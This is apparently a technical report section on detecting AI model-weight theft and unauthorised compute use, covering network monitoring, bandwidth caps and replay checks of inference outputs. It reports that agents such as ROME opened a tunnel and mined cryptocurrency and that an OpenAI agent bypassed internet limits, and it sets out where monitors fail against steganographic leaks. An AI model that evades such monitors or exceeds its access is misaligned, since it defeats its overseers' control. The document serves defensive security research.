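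Sensors can also depend on the same data and software to turn readings into alarms, which the table leaves out. Two probes with separate hosts and power supplies will still fail together if both compare their readings with the same faulty reference recording.

### Six layers of verification

States that want to check each other's AI projects face this problem on a much larger scale. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divide the verifier's task into four checks:

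- The operator described its declared work accurately.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A working paper based on 18 expert interviews defines a layer as a set of similar methods that covers all four checks. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
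|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Insecure designs and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips exchange | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power, temperature and similar readings | Imprecise, so small violations can go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
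| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Some layers combine several methods. For example, analogue sensors can indicate how much computing took place but not whether the operator described it truthfully, so the layer that uses them also includes re-running random segments of the declared work on chips that the verifier trusts.

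Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This is right for many faults. For example, a flaw in a chip's firmware would not stop an employee from reporting a violation. But some layers share dependencies. If network taps and analogue sensors rely on the same trusted chips to analyse their data, a hidden flaw in those chips could defeat both. A violator who involves only a few carefully vetted and closely watched people weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. It may be more realistic to think of three fairly independent groups (chips, external devices and people) than of six independent layers.

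Dependence between layers can also help the verifier. A state that wants to defeat the chips' security features needs people to find a vulnerability, alter a design or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might talk. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. Baker and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

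Adding layers also helps only if they strengthen the weakest of the four checks, because a rational violator will choose the one that is easiest to evade. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching an attempt to evade any one of the first three checks but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of detection is about 40%, and another sensor in the known data centres would not raise it.

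Some layers are more ready for use than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Counters built into the chip

The chip-based layer would repair the primary record itself. A tamper-resistant counter that can only increase could add up the operations a chip performs. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would keep the operator from replacing the counting program. The chip would then sign each total with a secret key that the operator cannot read. A verifier could subtract one quarter's total from the next to see how much computation took place, then compare the result with the declared work. O'Gara and colleagues include both these counters and secure meters among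 the components that such reporting might need.

Baker and colleagues think that features on the chip could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might also benefit, because governments confident in their ability to monitor chips might have less reason to restrict exports, which would give the companies more potential customers.

The main objection is that chip security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Some products have improved. For example, the protections on an up-to-date iPhone have become much harder to bypass. But AI chip makers compete on speed, and security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. An international verifier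 may also distrust the company that designed or made the chip.

A design flaw in a counter is especially serious because 100,000 chips of one model would all share it, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the secret key from a chip that reports its own location can forge its reports. The same would apply to a counter.

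These objections are strongest against relying on the counter alone. To go unnoticed, a forged total would still have to match the readings of an external current probe, and a probe with a different design and supplier is unlikely to share the counter's flaw. The counter can also reveal discrepancies too small to distinguish from the probe's measurement error. Together, they would provide much better evidence than two counters or two probes.

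Waiting for secure chips would leave existing data centres unmonitored for years. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if states gave them access. In 2024, they estimated that it would take engineers less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip and check its work. It therefore makes sense to start with inspections and external sensors, then add counters as operators replace their chips, while keeping the external sensors.

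## Detecting unauthorised data transfers from network traffic

When a server's own logs are missing, the equipment that carries its traffic may still have records of where the server sent data and how much. Most data centres already keep some of these records because engineers need them to find faults. In the table below, a proxy is a server that passes on web requests for other machines, a package server stores software for them to download, and a firewall blocks connections that break its rules.

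| Signal | What it can reveal | What encryption hides | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Which machines communicated, when, and how many bytes each sent | Nothing, as they hold no content | Routers and switches |
| Name lookups | Which outside sites a machine tried to find | The names, if the machine sends encrypted lookups to an outside server | The owner's DNS server |
| Proxy records | Which websites a machine used and how much it sent to each | Pages and files, unless the proxy decrypts the traffic | A separate proxy server |
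| Package-server records | Which software a machine downloaded or uploaded, and under which account | Nothing, as the server is one end of the connection | The package server, with a copy elsewhere |
| Refused connections | Attempts to reach forbidden destinations | Nothing | The firewall |
| Internal scanning | One machine trying to contact many others | Nothing | Switches inside the cluster |
| Firewall alerts | Traffic that matches a rule, such as a list of known cryptocurrency-mining addresses | Matches that depend on content | The firewall |

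Flow records are the natural starting point because they cover every kind of connection, but they are not always complete. Busy routers often build them from a sample of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Suppose a router examines one packet in 1,000. Copying 42 gigabytes of weights takes about 28 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so about 28,000 of them enter the sample, and the estimated total will usually be within about 1% of the true one. A connection of ten packets has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.999^10). Sampled records are therefore good enough for noticing the theft of a large model, but noticing a brief connection to a new address requires complete records at the boundary.

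A refused connection is informative even though no data left, because a training job rarely has a reason to try a forbidden address. Some refused connections are innocent, such as those from a program that tries and fails to send usage statistics to its maker every hour. These attempts are regular and always go to the same place, so an owner can identify them once and then look for new ones. Internal scanning is also informative, whether or not any machine responds. If a training server that normally communicates with a dozen other machines tries 5,000 addresses in a minute, something is wrong.

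### What encryption removes

Most internet traffic is encrypted, which hides the content, the file names and the particular page or folder on a site from the network equipment that carries it. That equipment can still record the source and destination addresses, the times and the approximate number of bytes. The name of the site is often visible too, because many programs send it unencrypted when they open a connection, although newer software can hide it.

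An observer can therefore see that a server sent 42 gigabytes to an outside address, but not whether the data were model weights or video. A proxy can recover some of this detail by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. This only works if the server's owner configures it to trust the proxy, so a cloud provider can't do it to a tenant who refuses. The proxy also decrypts passwords and customer data, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. It reveals little about files that were encrypted before they were sent, as backups usually are.

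Logs of name lookups are easier to keep. The owner can block every DNS server except its own, which then records every name that machines look up. The owner can also set that server to resolve only names on a permitted list.

### Where the sensor has to sit

An agent with administrator rights on the monitored server could alter a byte count kept there, so the count should come from the next device along the cable, which should have a separate login. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the physical machine hosting it can count the bytes, as long as the agent can't break out of the virtual machine.

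A cloud provider's equipment produces its customers' flow records, but a customer's own administrator can often switch off the recording or delete the results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Flow records need to go to a separate account that neither the agents nor the cluster's administrators can change. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the July 2026 intrusion, likewise lists the independence of prevention, detection and mitigation among its security lessons.

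The sensor's position also limits what it can detect. A router at the edge of a building doesn't record traffic between servers inside the building, so it would miss internal scanning. If many servers share one external address, a sensor outside the device that combines their traffic can't identify which server sent the data. A building may also have several outside connections, such as a second internet line or a separate management network. An outside verifier has to find all of them, because even a complete record of one connection doesn't include traffic on the others.

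### Permitted destinations and byte budgets

Monitoring traffic starts with a list of the destinations that each workload needs. A fine-tuning job on customer-support tickets, for example, needs the company's storage, package server, and logging and time servers, but not general internet access. The firewall should block traffic to any other destination, a policy known as default-deny.

Some evidence supports blocking outbound traffic by default. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* analyses 70 breaches and estimates that three controls could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: default-deny for outbound traffic, login with hardware keys, and allowing only approved programs to run. The figure is one author's judgement of past cases and covers all three controls together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic restriction would have achieved alone.

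A list of permitted destinations can also be too broad. Many companies store data with the same large cloud-storage services, so permitting a service's address may permit transfers to any customer's account on it. The list should name the company's own account, which requires a proxy or a provider setting that can distinguish between accounts.

Next, each workload gets a byte budget, the amount it may send to each destination. Suppose the fine-tuned model has 3 billion weights at two bytes each. The job has to send 6 gigabytes to storage, so a budget of 7 gigabytes leaves some room for retries. Another 20 megabytes might cover the log messages. If the job sends 12 gigabytes to storage, it has exceeded its budget even though the destination is allowed, and someone should check what the extra 6 gigabytes were. Downloads need a separate count, since installing software can bring in gigabytes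 while sending out very little.

The budget should cover several periods, because a small daily excess can disappear in normal variation. Suppose a group of servers normally sends 50 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the alarm sounds at 65. An extra 5 gigabytes a day has only about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm on any one day. Over 30 days, the excess adds up to 150 gigabytes. If the daily variations are independent, the standard deviation of the 30-day total is 5 × √30, or about 27 gigabytes, so the excess is more than five standard deviations and easy to notice. But 150 gigabytes is more than three copies of the 42-gigabyte model, so a monthly total would reveal the loss of smaller models too late.

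### How long a copy takes

A bandwidth limit slows excess traffic and gives staff time to respond, while an alarm only reports it. A file of S bytes takes 8S/r seconds to send over a connection limited to r bits per second. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it would take about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to send 42 GB | Time to send 1 TB | Data sent in 2.5 hours |
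|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 34 seconds | 13 minutes | 11 TB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 56 minutes | 22 hours | 113 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3.9 days | 93 days | 1.1 GB |
| 0.32 Mbit/s | 12 days | 289 days | 0.36 GB |

Limits this low are conceivable because a model's text output is tiny compared with the model itself. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), at 4 bytes each, sends 40,000 bytes a second, or 0.32 Mbit/s. An owner could cap the server's outbound traffic near that rate and still deliver every answer.

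In practice the cap has to be higher. If the server sends each token in a separate message with 200 bytes of addressing and formatting, its traffic rises to about 16 Mbit/s, enough to send 1 terabyte in under six days. Combining several tokens in one message would recover most of the difference. Images and video need far more capacity than text. The site also needs a cap on its total traffic. A hundred text servers at 0.32 Mbit/s each can together send 1 terabyte in 2.9 days, so an owner who only checks each server separately could miss a theft that uses all of them.

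Even under a strict cap, weights could leave inside permitted responses, and monitoring traffic volume alone can't detect this. The calculation should also use the smallest copy worth stealing. At half a byte per weight, the trillion-weight model takes 46 days to transfer at 1 Mbit/s instead of 93. The cap gives small secrets almost no protection, since a 100-kilobyte list of passwords passes through the same connection in less than a second.

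How much a cap helps depends on how fast people respond. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and an alert reached a human reviewer. The training run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent was looking for help with a search task, not copying weights, but the last column of the table shows what the same delay could mean in a theft. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief would have the whole 42-gigabyte model before the delay ended, while at 1 Mbit/s they would have less than 3% of it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI's fix also relied on destinations, restricting web requests to approved sites and adding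 blocking at two layers of the network.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections aimed at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would probably require unusual bandwidth, which security systems can block as suspicious. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table comes closest.

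In a longer report on the same protections, Anthropic calls the controls experimental and presents them as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case the weights eventually need that much protection. To limit outbound traffic, the company first had to understand how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection and response. However, the ASL-3 Standard is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or attackers working for states, so even a fully successful implementation would not show that bandwidth limits can stop them.

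Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists "high odds of detection" among its reasons for thinking there is a low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would copy its own weights to an outside server. It also describes limits and monitors on traffic to the internet and between clusters as a moderately effective extra defence against hidden weaknesses the model might insert into code. Both assessments are the company's judgements and not measured detection rates.

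The latest public account is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026. The company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as rigorous as before. This suggests that bandwidth controls are still in use, but the roadmap doesn't mention them by name, and Anthropic has redacted parts of the public version for security and other reasons.

Progress towards isolation is easier to follow. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. Most of the work had focused on measuring how much such isolation would slow people down, and less on physical security.

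### Updates, backups and checkpoints

Permitted work can produce traffic that looks very much like theft, and the most difficult case is checkpoint copying. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run that lets engineers resume after a crash. It contains the optimiser's working numbers as well as the weights, which with a common optimiser takes about 14 bytes per weight. A checkpoint of the 21-billion-weight model is therefore roughly 294 gigabytes, seven times the 42 gigabytes a thief would need. If the servers send one to a distant data centre every few hours, no sensible volume threshold can distinguish the copying from a theft.

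Keeping checkpoint storage inside the boundary helps, because the copies then don't count as egress. If they have to leave, the monitor can check the destination, time and size of each transfer against the training schedule. The monitor would then flag a second copy of a checkpoint, or one that leaves while no run is saving its state, even if it goes to the usual place.

Backups are also large, and they often go to another company. Exempting them from the budget would leave the biggest outbound connection in the building unwatched. Comparing the bytes that left with the bytes the backup service recorded as received in the sender's account is a better check. If 900 gigabytes left and only 850 arrived, the missing 50 need an explanation, which may just be repeated transmissions after network errors.

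Software updates send little data but cause many alarms about new destinations. Large software suppliers distribute updates from thousands of machines whose IP addresses change, so a list of permitted domain names stays accurate longer than a list of permitted IP addresses. Alternatively, the company can run its own package server and let only that server contact suppliers, so that the training servers don't need to contact outside addresses for updates. The package server then needs close monitoring, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one in July 2026.

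If there are too many alarms, no one will read them. Suppose each of 1,000 servers contacts a new destination for an innocent reason once every 100 days. That would produce ten false alarms a day, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours. With one real theft attempt a year, there would be about 3,650 false alarms for each real attempt. Grouping alarms by destination helps, because a hundred servers that contact the same new update address on one morning need only one investigation. The reviewer should still check how much data each server sent, in case one sent much more than the others.

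### Matching alerts to jobs

An alert gives an address and a time, but the owner needs to know which job or agent was responsible. The reviewer identifies the machine that held the address at that moment, then looks up what the scheduler was running on it. If the scheduler's records are also missing, package downloads and name lookups from the same machine can narrow the possibilities. These steps match records by time, so they depend on synchronised clocks.

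A match in time between alerts and a job is weaker evidence of a link the more of the time the job runs. If the job runs for a fraction f of the time, an unrelated alert falls within it with probability f, and n independent, unrelated alerts all do so with probability f^n. For a job that runs 30% of the time, five such alerts would all coincide with it about once in 400 cases (0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024), so a match can be strong evidence. For a job that runs 95% of the time, the probability is 77%, so the match is almost worthless as evidence. Alerts that come in bursts are not independent, and a burst of 50 may deserve no more weight than a single alert.

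If the match is ambiguous, the owner can pause the suspected job and check whether the traffic stops, then resume it and check whether the traffic returns. This test gives stronger evidence than correlation alone, but resuming the job is only safe if the firewall blocks the destination during the test.

### The ROME case

The clearest published example of this kind of matching comes from the team that built ROME, an open-source AI agent. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent was supposed to run commands only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

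*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a problem that came to light outside the training software. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations, all from the research team's training servers. Some were attempts to probe or access machines on the internal network, and others were traffic patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The alerts were serious enough for the team to meet urgently.

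At first the team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a badly configured filter for outbound traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the tool calls and programs that led to the traffic.

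In the incident the team found most striking, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone at that address reach into the machine, even if the firewall blocks all incoming connections. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training, raised its cost and exposed the team to legal trouble. According to the team, the agent hadn't been prompted to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks didn't require either.

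The mining shows that network traffic can sometimes reveal unauthorised compute use. Miners have to exchange messages with other computers to be paid, but the messages are small, so a byte budget alone would probably have missed them. A rule about destinations or traffic patterns was much more likely to detect them.

The match in time was probably not decisive by itself, because the team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, and with that many running, some episode is in progress at almost any moment. The commands in the model's logs are much stronger evidence. These logs, the primary record, had survived, and the team knew from the firewall where to look in them. Without them, the team might have traced the traffic to a server and a group of episodes, but would have struggled to rule out an intruder.

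In response, the team reviewed the logs of its entire dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built tasks with hidden security traps and paired them with examples of safe solutions for later training. *Let It Flow* also describes a proxy that controls the sandboxes' outbound connections and separate network rules for each sandbox. It is unclear from the safety passage whether these were already in force when the alerts began, or how the traffic got past them if they were. The passage also has no alert counts from before and after the new training, so readers can't judge whether the response worked.

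The claims that the tunnel and the mining occurred, that the agent was responsible and that no prompt had requested them all rest on the authors' account. The passage gives no date, number of alerts or amount of GPU time, and it includes no raw logs that an outsider could use to repeat the match. The firewall was separate from the training software, so a fault in that software is unlikely to have produced false alerts. Whether the agent acted without outside influence is harder to establish, because that depends on the prompts and on everything the agent read during the episodes.

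## Detecting model weights leaking through permitted outputs

A server that answers customers' questions constantly sends text to new people, so its owner can't block its outbound traffic or treat every new recipient as suspicious. Someone who has taken control of the server could use steganography to hide the model's weights, piece by piece, in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice posing as a customer.

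Monitoring traffic volume won't reveal weights hidden in permitted outputs, because they add no traffic. A 400-token answer takes up about 1,600 bytes whether or not it contains hidden data, and it goes to the customer who asked for it. Inspecting the text isn't much better. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording, and concludes that a capable attacker could evade both.

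The defender's main advantage is that anyone with the same model can repeat the computation behind an answer. If a trusted server gives a different answer to the same prompt, someone may have tampered with the answer on the suspect server.

### Replaying a response

The check begins at the gateway, the machine that passes messages between customers and the server running the model. The gateway records each prompt, response and the settings used. A trusted server later runs the same model on the recorded prompt, and a program compares the new output with the recorded response token by token.

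This works only if both servers make the same random choices. For each position in a response, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. In one common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total, which is why the same question can get different answers. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed. A replay with the recorded seed uses the same random numbers, so it should pick the same tokens.

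The trusted server reads the recorded response and works out, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the preceding text. It doesn't write a new answer because one different word near the beginning could change everything after it.

Replay can detect only departures from the model's normal computation. If an agent reads a password file and repeats the password in its answer, replaying the same context on the trusted server will produce the same tokens and therefore no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that reveal their own weights as intended behaviour. The check therefore helps against a compromised server, but an owner who distrusts the model itself still needs other monitors.

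### Why honest servers disagree

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs make similar but much smaller errors, which usually change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied.

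The order of additions often depends on how many requests a server processes together, which varies with demand. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers this the main reason identical requests get different answers. The type of GPU and the software also affect the answers. Mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many components, may be especially sensitive, because a tiny difference can change which components they use.

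The disagreements are small but common. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched when both servers used the same seed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input, and 16 of 20 repetitions matched completely. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the responses, the text continued in only one way. For a Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8%.

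Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of this variation. The verifier could then require an exact match if both servers use the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues expect that statistical checks will still be needed because real operators use several kinds of GPU and customised software.

### A limit on how much can leak

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the server completely but can't alter the gateway's records or the trusted server. They tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens.

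The detection rule sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if small numerical errors could plausibly explain why the server chose it, given the seed. A token that fails this test is "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top before the random step, and "dangerous" if it did not. The main results used a rank cutoff of 8.

The team then calculated the most information that tokens could carry under this rule, whatever method the attacker used. If the rule accepts only one token at a position, that position carries no information. A choice between two tokens can carry at most one bit, and a choice among eight at most three. A server that could send any token in the vocabulary could leak about 16 bits per token.

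For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the maximum leak rate to roughly 0.08 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what it would be without the check. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days, and by then staff might have found the intruder or the model might be obsolete.

The factor of 200 probably overstates the improvement. A server that used all 16 bits would send gibberish, which even a simple filter would notice, so the improvement over a leak in fluent text is smaller. Rinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens acceptable. But the limit is a worst case that a real attacker would struggle to reach.

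The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. Both figures are the share of honest tokens that the rule classes as dangerous. Even at the lower rate, a server producing 10,000 tokens a second would cause about one false flag every second. Rinberg and colleagues let the owner decide how many flags should trigger an alarm.

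### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker may never send a clearly suspicious response, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many responses. Repeating an ordinary statistical test isn't a good way to do this, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition. A test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, run on new data every day for 1,000 days, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

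*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) instead uses an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the server is honest, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop and check it, so a high score is evidence that the server is dishonest.

Suppose a replay disagrees clearly with 2% of honest responses and 6% of leaking ones. A mismatch is three times as likely if the server is leaking (0.06/0.02), so each one multiplies the evidence for a leak by 3. Each match multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so about 26 matches cancel one mismatch. A leaking server produces a mismatch every 17 responses on average, so the evidence for a leak tends to grow. An honest server produces one every 50 on average, so the evidence tends to shrink.

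For an honest server, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the owner wants at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm (α = 0.001) and sounds the alarm when the score reaches 1/α, or 1,000. If monitoring stops at that point, or after a fixed number of responses if the score never gets there, the expected score at the stop is still 1, because no stopping rule of this kind can make a fair game profitable. If the chance of reaching 1,000 were greater than 1 in 1,000, those cases alone would push the expected score above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α, however large the fixed number is, so the limit holds for as long as monitoring lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality.

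To estimate how soon a leak triggers the alarm, it is easier to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The average gain per leaking response is:

0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

The alarm triggers when the total reaches ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, which takes about 6.91/0.0267 ≈ 260 leaking responses on average. The exact figure is about 15 higher because the last mismatch usually takes the score past 1,000. Reducing α to 0.0001 adds only about 86 responses.

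### Results on four models

Counting responses with any mismatch would be nearly useless, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model. Their monitor also measures the gap between the two leading candidate tokens. Numerical error is a good explanation for a mismatch when the two were almost tied, but a poor one when one was far ahead. The monitor computes a separate score for each of seven minimum gaps and averages the scores.

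For each model, the team used 125 honest responses to set the gaps and another 125 to estimate how often honest responses exceed them. The team set the alarm threshold at 200, which corresponds to α = 0.005. Allowing another 0.005 for errors in the estimates gives a total false-alarm limit of 1%.

The team tested an attacker who couldn't see the seed and a stronger one who could. For each setting, they drew 1,000 sequences of 250 responses from a test set. The last three columns of the table give the share of the stronger attacker's sequences that triggered an alarm at three leak rates, measured in bits per token.

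| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Without the seed: median responses to alarm | With the seed: 0.007–0.010 | With the seed: 0.017–0.026 | With the seed: 0.030–0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected every sequence from the attacker without the seed and raised no alarms on honest sequences. That attacker also leaked faster, at 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, so the seed doesn't explain the whole difference between the attackers.

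Results against the stronger attacker were much worse for OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest responses contained more mismatches that near-ties couldn't explain. But the team points out that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

Even an undetected leak can be too slow for stealing a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, one server producing 10,000 tokens a second would take about 35 years to leak 42 gigabytes of weights. A hundred such servers would take about 130 days, so the check works best alongside limits on total output. Like a bandwidth cap, the check does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, which one server produces in less than a second.

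For comparison, the team raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous. This policy flagged at least 98% of honest sequences and missed every leak by the attacker who lacked the seed. The result shows the danger of acting on single tokens, but it is weaker evidence against Rinberg and colleagues' proposal, which never recommended that policy.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the 1,000 sequences are weaker evidence than they might seem because all those for a given model reuse the same 250 honest responses. The server also processed only one request at a time. Changing demand is a major cause of honest mismatches, so a busy commercial server might produce more.

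### Capturing the response and trusting the replay

The gateway must record what the customer receives. If the suspect server kept the record, it could store a clean response and send a different one. The gateway also needs to match each outgoing response to a prompt, and nobody should be able to change the record later. If the gateway stops recording, replay can't check the responses sent during that time, because there is no record to compare against.

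The seed should come from outside the suspect server too, because a server that can choose its seeds can influence its answers without causing mismatches. Hiding the seed from the part of the server that an attacker might control would also force the attacker into the easier case in the table, but the random step would then have to run in a separate component.

The trusted server needs different administrators and preferably different software from the suspect server. If the same malicious update reaches both, the replay may reproduce the tampered answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using an older copy of the code from before the intrusion, or keeping the trusted server almost completely disconnected. The trusted server only has to send out its verdicts, so a very low bandwidth limit would not interfere.

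Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted replay, but they are still far too slow for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, running one inference with the Llama-2-70B model and proving only a sample of the computation took about 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

### When calibration stops being valid

The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only if honest mismatches are no more common during monitoring than during calibration. In the simplified example, if a software update raises the honest mismatch rate from 2% to 3%, the chance that an honest server will ever trigger the alarm could rise from 0.1% to about 9%. At a mismatch rate of 4%, a false alarm is certain eventually, after about 1,800 responses on average.

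Changing the GPU or software can greatly increase how far a trusted server's preferred token is ahead of the recorded one. Karvonen and colleagues measured this gap, leaving out tokens that the server's filters had excluded. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of GPU and software as the trusted server, only one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.01. That threshold rose to 4.02 with an older type of GPU and to 5.24 with different software. It was only 1.80 when some of the model's working data was deliberately stored at lower precision, so an honest change of equipment could look worse than a real departure from the declared settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, changing the GPU or software hardly mattered.

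Owners should therefore recalibrate after any change to the model, GPUs or software, using prompts similar to those customers send. They also have to know that the server wasn't leaking weights during calibration, because otherwise the monitor would treat the leak as normal. Power monitors that use reference recordings have the same problem.

A small calibration set makes the monitor less sensitive. If a kind of mismatch never occurs in 125 calibration responses, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method still has to allow for an honest rate of up to 5.6%. With 12,500 responses, that allowance would fall to about 0.06%. For owners with plenty of trusted traffic, a larger calibration set is probably the easiest way to detect slower leaks.

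Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up responses in which a smaller model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. Replaying responses generated this way may require the server to record extra information about how it chose each token.

An alarm also doesn't prove theft. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, two companies' answers diverged from the reference, probably largely because those companies used an older prompt format. Bugs can cause mismatches too, so the check can also help owners find them.

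### What replay costs and how much to sample

Replaying a response takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server has the whole text and can process all positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that replaying is three to five times as efficient for short texts. Replaying every response would then increase compute use by roughly 20% to 33%. An owner could hold each response until it passes, but customers would wait longer.

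Replaying a random sample of responses takes less compute than replaying all of them. If 1% of responses are leaking weights, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes don't depend on total traffic, so at a million responses a day, 12,460 would be about 1.2% of them. The selection must be unpredictable, or an attacker could leak weights only through responses that won't be replayed.

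However, sampling a leaking response doesn't guarantee recognising it. In the simplified example, if only 1% of responses leak, the overall mismatch rate rises from 2% to 2.04%. The monitor's score would then tend to fall. Even with the best possible multipliers, it would take about 1.7 million replayed responses to reach the alarm level.

Grouping responses by customer helps if all the leaking responses go to one account. That account's score would reach 1,000 after about 260 replayed responses, even if the account makes up a tiny share of traffic. Monitoring 1,000 accounts separately creates more chances for a false alarm, but lowering α for each account to one in a million keeps the total chance below 0.1%. The lower α raises the average number of replayed responses needed for an alarm to about 520. An attacker could spread the leak over many accounts, so it makes sense to score each server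 too. Rinberg and colleagues find no grouping that works best against every attacker.

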